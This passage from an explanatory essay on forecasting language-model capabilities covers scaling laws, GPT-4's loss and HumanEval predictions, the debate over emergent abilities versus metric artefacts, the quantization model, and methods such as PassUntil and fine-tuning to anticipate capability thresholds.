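where C is training compute, c is the floor, and a and b are constants, with b negative so that loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, used none of its partial results, and reports that it was very accurate.

OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast is strong evidence that a developer can predict loss across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but the conditions were favourable. The smaller models used the same methods as GPT-4, and OpenAI had worked to make its training behave predictably at different scales. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, partly because loss on such a large dataset is less noisy than other measures. Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's compute or size.

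OpenAI also tried to predict a task score. HumanEval is a benchmark in which a model writes short functions in Python, and a program checks whether they work. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over a group of problems, and reversed the sign. The result, which is zero for a model that always succeeds, approximately followed a power law in compute:

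−average(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are new constants. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical pass rate starts at 10% and that ten times more compute halves the quantity on the left. The typical pass rate then rises unevenly, to 32%, 56% and 75% with successive tenfold increases in compute, even though the underlying law is smooth.

For this forecast, OpenAI used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report's graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

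Excluding the hardest problems matters more than that miss. The method works only if every model in the fit solves each problem at least once in many attempts, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI was therefore forecasting how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. This is useful, but the curve leaves out any problem that no small model ever solves. Even a perfect loss forecast wouldn't show whether a larger model would solve those problems, because loss is an average over many kinds of text.

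Another task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can tell if somebody was right to take a bet, given the odds at the time. If a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, taking it was a mistake even for someone who won. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the bet by its result. A trivial forecast would therefore have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

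### What a break looks like

A simple power law can't turn around like this, because it always moves in one direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can. It joins several power laws, each of which is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and a break is the bend where one line gives way to the next. With one break, the formula is

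y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the score or error and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of the first line. The break lies at x = d, c₁ is the change in slope, and f controls how gradual the bend is.

A sharp break is very hard to detect in advance. With f = 0.1, c₁ = 1 and a = 0, y is only 0.01% below the first line at half the distance to the break, a gap that almost any noise would hide. At twice the distance, y is half of what the first line predicts.

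Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four others on benchmark data, and it gave the best extrapolation for 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The formula could fit nearly any smooth curve with enough breaks, so its extrapolation to held-out points is more convincing than a close fit would be.

The formula did need data from around the break to predict it. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only if their data extended to at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they needed less data, but it still had to extend to about 415 examples.

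Even the trend in loss may bend slightly. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results gave different projections, and suggested that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large models. A slight bend is less likely to mislead a forecast than a sharp one, but it could still matter when extrapolating to a thousand times the compute.

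### Is compute the main driver?

Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that compute is the key to AI progress as a whole, which is a much broader claim than that compute predicts loss. It accepts that better algorithms are vital, but argues that the most important ones, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, mattered because they let developers use more compute effectively. Some evidence also suggests that researchers need more compute to develop new algorithms. Epoch AI expects existing text, images and other data to suffice for at least a few more years, and developers can use compute to generate more.

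This is a good case for treating compute as a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can predict the effect of new algorithms from compute trends. Bengio and colleagues cite projections that training methods will use compute two to six times more efficiently each year, which compounds to between 8-fold and 216-fold over three years. The difference between fourfold and fivefold annual growth in compute is only a factor of about two over the same period, so uncertainty about methods matters more for forecasting what models can do. Bengio and colleagues consider anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration plausible by 2030, and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

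Epoch AI describes reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering, as a difficult case for forecasting. Many researchers had expected models would need to make better use of test-time compute, and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models also works better with more compute. But Epoch AI concedes that sudden algorithmic progress in areas where AI struggles is inherently hard to predict. It limits its capability forecasts to benchmarks on which AI has already begun to improve, and treats those forecasts as a minimum.

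OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute, which suggests that more compute doesn't always produce a better model. Bengio and colleagues report that GPT-4.5 followed the scaling laws, yet OpenAI discontinued it.

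## From loss to task scores: why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

Even when loss falls as predicted, scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing across many model sizes and then rise sharply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication against training compute. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. The version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, scored well above zero. Google's LaMDA began to succeed only at about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have predicted that the larger ones would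 also score close to zero.

A flat curve can also lead people to the wrong explanation for a model's failure. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance when given one example first. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

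The scale at which an ability appears depends partly on how developers trained a particular family of models, and Wei and colleagues didn't claim that each ability has a fixed critical size. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. PaLM may have had better training data, and it handled digits differently.

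### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the rule accepts it only if every token is right, and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, then

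score ≈ p^L

For an answer of 30 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 90% gives a score of 0.9^30, or about 4%, while 99% gives 0.99^30, or about 74%. In the table below, the per-token error rate halves from each row to the next.

| Per-token accuracy | Score with 5-token answers | Score with 30-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | under 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
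| 97.5% | 88% | 47% |
| 98.75% | 94% | 69% |

If the error rate follows a power law in compute, each row requires the same multiple of the previous row's compute. The model improves at a steady pace throughout, but the 30-token score stays near zero for the first few rows and then climbs quickly.

A small test makes the climb look even sharper. A model with 80% per-token accuracy answers only about one in 800 questions correctly when each answer is 30 tokens long, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. A forecaster then can't distinguish it from a model that can't do the task at all.

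Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 and related models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they required the whole answer to be right, scores on longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the same answers, the models improved smoothly with size. After they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers.

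Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. The 92% figure alone is weak evidence, because both metrics are very common. LaMDA's results are more convincing, because its jumps on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. Networks that reconstruct images improved smoothly with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when a reconstruction counted only if its error fell below a cutoff.

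Some abilities may also have been listed as emergent by chance. BIG-Bench's 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families make about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million, which seems to be a mistake). Anyone who searches that many curves will probably find a few that jump at random.

The formula p^L is only an approximation, because token errors aren't independent. A model that gets nine answers in ten completely right and every token of the tenth wrong also has a per-token accuracy of 90%, but its task score is 90%, not the 4% the formula gives. To convert per-token accuracy into a task score, a forecaster therefore needs to know whether the errors are spread evenly across answers or concentrated in a few.

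### What the argument leaves standing

People who use a model usually need the whole answer to be correct. A bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, and so are many programs with one wrong symbol. At 90% per-token accuracy, a user would have to discard about 24 of every 25 answers of 30 tokens. At 99%, they would discard about one in four. Usefulness therefore changes as abruptly as the score, even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

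*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows it improving smoothly. For forecasting, it matters more whether anyone measured the finer score in advance. If so, a forecaster can extrapolate per-token accuracy and convert it to a task score, which is a trivial forecast. Without that score, the forecaster has only a row of zeros to extrapolate from. The finer score can be measured only on tasks that somebody has already listed and written correct answers for.

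Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric's role. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their task scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that this improvement didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Smoother metrics don't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU, the exam-like test from the previous section, and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability that models gave to the correct answer all began to improve only when pre-training loss fell below a certain threshold. The paper therefore proposes to define emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.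 *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that one should ask how a metric relates to actual mastery of the task, and not merely whether it is continuous. A smooth curve can consist largely of changes in how a model guesses.

Some tasks are also impossible for some models under any metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. The paper offers this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. The counterexample refutes the claim that no ability is really emergent, but it provides little evidence about how many of the abilities on the published lists are like this one.

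Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in their paper that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that there was no evidence that the whole was "greater than the sum of its parts". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

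### Why the wrong answers matter

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and on these even a perfect forecast of the loss on every correct answer would not be enough to predict the score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from loss to score for five model families and twelve benchmarks.

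On a multiple-choice question, a model first assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The negative logarithm of this probability is the loss on that answer. The scorer then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model gets the point if the correct option has the highest probability.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between training compute and the result at each stage. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. After the scorer rescaled the probabilities, only 40% did, and the correlations fell further when answers were scored simply as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

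Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends partly on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one 40%. It gets the question right if it gives each of the others 20%, but wrong if it gives one of them 60%. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probability given to the correct option.

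A larger model can even get a question wrong that a smaller one got right, despite having a lower loss on the correct answer. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 1% to the correct option and 0.5% to the most tempting wrong one, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model assigns them 4% and 5%. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 4.6 to 3.2, but the larger model now picks the wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options do tend to rise together with compute, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising what kind of answer is needed. But among cases with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

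These shifts need not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option. The Brier score didn't restore the correlation either, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 argument, since a metric can make a curve look smoother and still be hard to predict from compute.

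A forecaster could fit a separate curve for each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might work, but they didn't test whether such curves extrapolate well. They studied only multiple-choice questions and models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller for models that write out their reasoning before answering.

### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

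*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for how a model's total loss can fall smoothly even if it learns some abilities suddenly. It supposes that what a model learns comes in separate units, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model has either learned it or not. Some quanta help to predict text more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

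The final assumption is that the frequencies with which the quanta help follow a power law. If k is a quantum's place in the order, the share of predictions that depend on it is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is a number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a quantum reduces the loss from b to a on the predictions that depend on it. The total loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta is then a, plus b − a for each prediction that depends on a quantum it hasn't learned. Adding up those remaining shares gives approximately

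L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

The distance between the loss and its floor a is therefore a power law in n. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so loss also follows a power law in model size. Kaplan and colleagues had measured this kind of relation, but here it consists entirely of small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly available language models. At that value, a model that learns ten times as many quanta closes only about 17% of the remaining distance to the loss floor. A model that has learned 1,000 quanta and learns one more closes about α/n of the remaining distance, or 0.008%. That change is too small to notice in a measured loss curve, but the added quantum could determine whether the model succeeds at a task that needs it.

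The formula also leaves out what the quanta are. Suppose the 1,001st quantum is three-digit subtraction and the 5,000th is the rules of chess. If the two swapped ranks and frequencies, the loss curve would stay the same. Someone who knew α exactly and predicted the loss perfectly would know roughly how many more quanta a larger model would learn, but not which ones.

A model can do a task that needs several quanta only once it has learned the rarest of them. If a task needs the 200th, 500th and 5,000th quanta, a model that has learned only the first 500 may still fail completely, and under the theory's assumptions it would have to be ten times larger to succeed. Scores rise gradually when a task needs many quanta spread across the learning order and partial progress earns partial credit. The theory therefore allows for both smooth and abrupt task curves.

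Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to check that this could happen. It contained 500 subtasks, and in each one a small neural network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law, so some were far more common than others. The total loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the network or the amount of data. But on each subtask, the network made almost no progress up to a certain scale and then learned it quickly. It learned the common subtasks first.

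The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size, as the theory predicts for tokens that depend on a single quantum, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues admit that it may be simpler to suppose that learning is gradual. They also had no repeated runs at each size, so the sudden drops could be noise.

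"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tries to identify quanta, the discrete skills it proposes that models learn, by grouping tokens whose errors would change a model's weights in similar ways. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. On a log-log plot of group size against rank, the slope was about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but not a strong test of it.

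Other work partly supports the quantization model. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that models learn more frequent tokens earlier and are less likely to forget them. But it argues that some capabilities depend on others that a model has to learn first, whereas the quantization model treats quanta as independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

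Still, the theory suggests a way to forecast a particular skill. If a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill, one that helps a tenth as often should take ten times as much data. A developer who saw one skill appear after 100 billion tokens could predict that the rarer one would appear after about a trillion. But the developer would have to name the skill and estimate how often it helps to predict the training text, and the loss curve doesn't provide either piece of information.

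### How well do forecasts of task scores work?

Owen (2024) tested how well training compute predicts benchmark scores. The data, described in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall performance rose with compute along a fairly smooth S-curve. When Owen extrapolated to ten times more compute, his forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points. His forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by an average of 18 points, which was still much better than chance.

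An error of 18 points is a practical problem, because a model forecast to succeed at a single task 50% of the time might succeed 32% or 68% of the time.

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) also forecast an average, the error rate over 17 tests, by first predicting a model's loss and then predicting the error rate from the loss. Training the models needed to fit the formula for loss took about 100 hours on one AI chip, and training those needed for the formula for task errors took about 1,000. Besides being less certain, the link from loss to scores therefore takes more compute to measure.

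Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to that study's 46 individual tasks and counted how many scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. Scores on the other 28 got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. The tasks were well-known tests, including the irregular ones.

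Lourie and colleagues also found that details of the set-up could change the conclusion. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure their loss on the same text. With one choice of that text, models trained on a dataset called RedPajama seemed to improve faster at answering questions about a conversation than models trained on another dataset, C4. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead, C4 seemed better, even though the models and their task scores were the same.

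The same task can also look regular in one study and irregular in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in the data from the 46-task study but followed a clean curve in a separate set of models with up to a billion parameters. The two studies used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, seemed to have no trend in the separate set, apparently because those models covered too narrow a range of loss.

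Because no single formula fits all these curves, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small neural network, NeuNeu, trained on the histories of 144 training runs and 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes a new model's task scores from the first 20% of its training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of text, and predicts the task scores for the remaining 80%.

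NeuNeu's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula, even though Hu and colleagues gave the formula an unfair advantage by supplying the true future loss. NeuNeu also did well on model families it hadn't seen in training, including one with a different architecture. The formula's errors on these families were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models.

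Hu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the individual token probabilities, since two models can have the same average loss but different strengths. But most of the gain seems to come from the history of scores. A version of NeuNeu trained without any information about loss still beat the S-shaped formula on nine of the ten benchmarks in their main comparison. On HellaSwag, for example, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the average error was 4.0 points for the formula, 0.9 for the version without loss, and 0.5 for the full version.

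### Why the results differ

The 18-point error in 2024 and the 2-point error in 2026 are not directly comparable, because the forecasting tasks differed. Owen forecast the scores of models with ten times more compute. Hu and colleagues forecast the rest of a run from its first fifth, at most a fivefold increase in compute, with the same model and data throughout. Their scores also varied less. Guessing each task's average score from past runs gave errors of only about 2 to 9 points on the ten benchmarks.

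Averaging explains much of the gap between Owen's two figures. If the errors on 20 tasks were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, averaging would reduce an 18-point error to about 18/√20, or 4 points. The actual average error was 6 points, which suggests that the errors were partly correlated (though the two figures may not cover exactly the same tasks).

The studies also define success differently. Lourie and colleagues asked whether a curve had a particular shape, while Owen and Hu and colleagues measured the size of the errors. Lourie and colleagues count a task as irregular if its score rises sharply along an S-curve, but a flexible method might still predict that score well if the rise has already begun. Conversely, if every model so far has scored at chance on a task, it is easy to predict the next score with a small error until a model learns the task.

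Keeping more of the set-up fixed also makes forecasts more accurate, as it did for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score. Owen combined models from many developers, and some of his error comes from differences in their data and methods. Forecasts of the whole industry's progress can't avoid such errors, because competitors don't keep their methods fixed.

Some disagreement may come from how researchers fit the trends. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling trends and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results. It also showed that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can change a study's conclusions. A published law for task scores is therefore best treated as a claim about one set-up until someone has checked it in another.

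### Are new abilities like water freezing?

Wei and colleagues called the sudden rise in scores a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as water freezing. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, holds that the term is more than a metaphor and that Wei and colleagues made it rigorous. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) more cautiously use phase transitions as an analogy for the way AI systems seem to gain new abilities at certain thresholds.

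GPT-3's arithmetic appears to improve suddenly when one marks whole answers, but the jump disappears when one counts wrong tokens. Marking whole answers makes a steady improvement look sudden. This differs from water freezing, where the density, the hardness and the heat needed to warm the water all change at the same temperature, so the transition doesn't depend on what one chooses to measure.

Some abrupt changes also appear in continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same point in several such measures, including word length and vocabulary growth, and argues that they reflect a real reorganisation inside the model. In Michaud and colleagues' artificial dataset, the loss on each subtask also fell abruptly, without pass-or-fail scoring. These results show that neural networks can change suddenly, but they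 come from small models or artificial tasks, and they don't show that large language models acquired arithmetic or law in the same way.

A sudden change in performance may also follow a gradual change inside the model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models slowly built up useful internal features while still performing badly, then quickly mastered the whole task.

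The threshold is also a problem for the analogy. Chemists can calculate how much salt lowers the freezing point of water, but nobody has a comparable rule to explain why PaLM managed 14 tasks that models with more than twice as many parameters failed. Loss may be a better equivalent of temperature than model size is, but Lourie and colleagues found that the relation between loss and task scores depends on the text used to measure the loss.

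Some examples have no measured threshold. Kolt and colleagues mention o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in 2024, which solved over 25% of the problems on a difficult mathematics benchmark where earlier models had solved 2%. This was a big surprise, but o3 differed from those models in its training and in how much computation it used to answer. Two results from different kinds of model can't show whether performance jumped suddenly or rose steeply but gradually.

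A phase transition can be predictable. Anyone who knows water's freezing point can predict ice with a thermometer. But David Hume wrote of an Indian prince who had never experienced frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly from his experience, because no amount of data from a warm climate would have shown that water turns solid. AI forecasters are in the prince's position each time a new ability appears, because they can't infer the scale at which models will learn it from the scale at which models learned to add.

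## Detecting an ability before it shows in test scores

Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, 100 failures rule out only success rates above roughly 3%. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is close to 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 failures and 0.003% for 100,000.

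A 3% success rate can matter a great deal, because it would produce about 30,000 successes in a million attempts. But a test with 100 attempts could miss the ability. If the true rate is 1%, a test of that size will show no successes more than a third of the time.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A model that answers 25 of 100 four-option questions correctly may be guessing, but its true accuracy could be as high as about 33%. Neither result is precise enough for a forecaster to conclude that the model lacks the ability.

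### Sampling until the model succeeds

The most direct remedy is to let the model try each question more times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that built NeuNeu, do this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* with a method called PassUntil. The model generates answers to a question until r of them pass a program's check, where r is 1 or 2. If this takes K answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. Since a model might never succeed, they stop after 10,000 attempts on coding problems and 100,000 on other tasks.

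To extrapolate these rates, they assume that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero as a power of model size N, with the same exponent α for every token. The probability of writing the whole answer is then

success rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where c is a constant that depends on the question. The negative logarithm of the success rate is therefore a power law, the same shape that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding score.

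Hu and colleagues trained one series of models on code and another on a mix of code and other text. They fitted the formula to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion.

| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.352% | 0.346% |
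| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.311% | 0.261% |

Emoji Movie asks a model to name a film from a plot told in emojis, and researchers had often cited it as an emergent ability. The prediction was about 19% too high, but far more useful than a series of zero scores. The almost exact match on HumanEval is probably partly luck, given the larger errors elsewhere. The forecasts are also short-range, because the 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest model used in the fit.

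One hard HumanEval problem shows how the calculation works and how fragile it can be. The three smallest models never solved it. The next three had these success rates:

| Parameters | Success rate | −ln(success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 billion | 0.0625% | 7.38 |
| 0.89 billion | 0.1875% | 6.28 |
| 1.54 billion | 0.8125% | 4.81 |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the first and last columns gives

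success rate ≈ exp(−5.78·N^(−0.38))

with N in billions. For 2.45 billion parameters, N^(−0.38) is about 0.71, the exponent is about −4.1, and the predicted success rate is 1.6%. The same formula reaches 50% at about 275 billion parameters.

All the published rates for this problem are multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that the three models passed 1, 3 and 13 times in 1,600 attempts. If the smallest model had passed twice instead of once, the fit would still predict a similar pass rate at 2.45 billion parameters (1.3%). But the predicted model size needed for a 50% pass rate would rise from 275 billion to about 1.4 trillion parameters, so a single lucky or unlucky answer can change the long-range forecast by a factor of five.

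Correct answers also have to reflect the ability being tested. Some film titles in Emoji Movie are common words, such as "it", and small models named them by accident about as often as larger ones did. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions for this reason. Such accidents can account for most of a score of 0.01%, though they hardly affect a score of 60%.

Multiple-choice questions are a harder case because guessing already gives a high score, and Hu and colleagues limit PassUntil to tasks where a guesser would score zero. Running time is another obstacle. If each attempt takes an AI agent an hour, 100,000 attempts made one after another would take over 11 years, although many copies can work in parallel.

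### When growth speeds up

Measuring a trend more carefully doesn't guarantee that it will continue. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which a model has to learn an unusual rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula predicts, because the exponent α grew with model size. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

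The need to get every step right can't explain this kind of acceleration, although it can make a score look abrupt, as it does with long answers. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows their formula, requiring many steps would make the exponent shrink as models grow. Easy steps improve quickly at first, but the slowest-improving step eventually limits progress on the whole task.

They suggest instead that a network contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, and succeeds if any one of them produces the answer. Suppose one circuit succeeds with probability exp(−5·N^(−0.2)) and another with probability exp(−20·N^(−0.6)), where N is again in billions. At one billion parameters, the first circuit succeeds 0.7% of the time and the second 0.0000002%. At 100 billion, the first succeeds about 14% of the time and the second about 28%.

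This is very close to the hidden term in the earlier curve y = x + 0.000001x³. In the small model, the weaker circuit would show up only about once in 500 million attempts. The other circuit would have succeeded millions of times by then, so nobody would notice the weaker one. Researchers would have to tell the circuits apart inside the network, because measuring the success rate more precisely would not be enough. Hu and colleagues tested their idea only by fitting curves, which they admit is superficial, and a formula for two circuits has more constants to adjust than a formula for one.

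Researchers can sometimes observe internal progress in small networks, as in the experiments on "quiet" features that build up while a model still performs badly. But they have to know which features to look for, which is much easier once the network has learned the task and it is too late for a forecast.

### Estimating a threshold with fine-tuning

A forecaster can also ask how low a model's loss must fall before an ability appears. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* converts such a threshold into a model size. For a fixed amount of training text, performance rises above chance when N exceeds

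N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here η is the threshold and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with that much text. N₀ and α are constants from the fitted loss curve. With α = 0.34, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 10% error in η − L∞ changes the required size by roughly 30%.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) offers some support from small models that learned to recall and continue sequences of numbers. Larger models acquired the abilities after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired each ability at nearly the same loss, about 0.065 for one and slightly over 0.1 for another. The one exception was a tiny model that began to improve on one measure at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

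A forecaster normally learns η only after some model has crossed the threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) try to estimate it earlier. They found that when they fine-tuned models on examples of a task, performance rose above chance at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, and that more examples produced a larger shift. A forecaster can therefore fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples, measure the threshold for each number, and extrapolate to the threshold for a model given almost no examples.

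They describe the threshold after fine-tuning on D examples as

E(D) = k·(log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants to fit. For the forecast, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which is about five. They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models for which saved copies from different stages of training are available. They fitted the formula to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked the result against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

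| Benchmark | Predicted threshold loss | Actual threshold loss | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

The predictions in the table used all the available copies of the small model. To test how far ahead the method works, Snell and colleagues then left out the later copies and counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 0.1. If the compute of the largest models grows fivefold a year, a 4.3-fold lead in compute is about 11 months, and a 1.9-fold lead is about five months.

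An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, where every model was trained on the same amount of text, loss fell from 1.675 at 13 billion parameters to 1.575 at 34 billion. By that measure, a forecast could count as successful and still be off by a factor of 2.6 in model size. The comparison is rough because LLaMA 2 and OpenLLaMA were trained on different text, but the permitted error seems to be of about the same order as the forecast's lead.

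The method is also sensitive to which examples are used for fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples for each quantity of data. On CommonsenseQA, using both sets of samples gave an error of 0.003. Using only one set gave an error of 0.035, and using only the other gave an error of 1.557, large enough to make the forecast useless. Someone forecasting a future model wouldn't know which set would give the more accurate forecast.

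Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that none of the available models could really do. The LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning the models on different amounts of data, they predicted that performance would begin to rise at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

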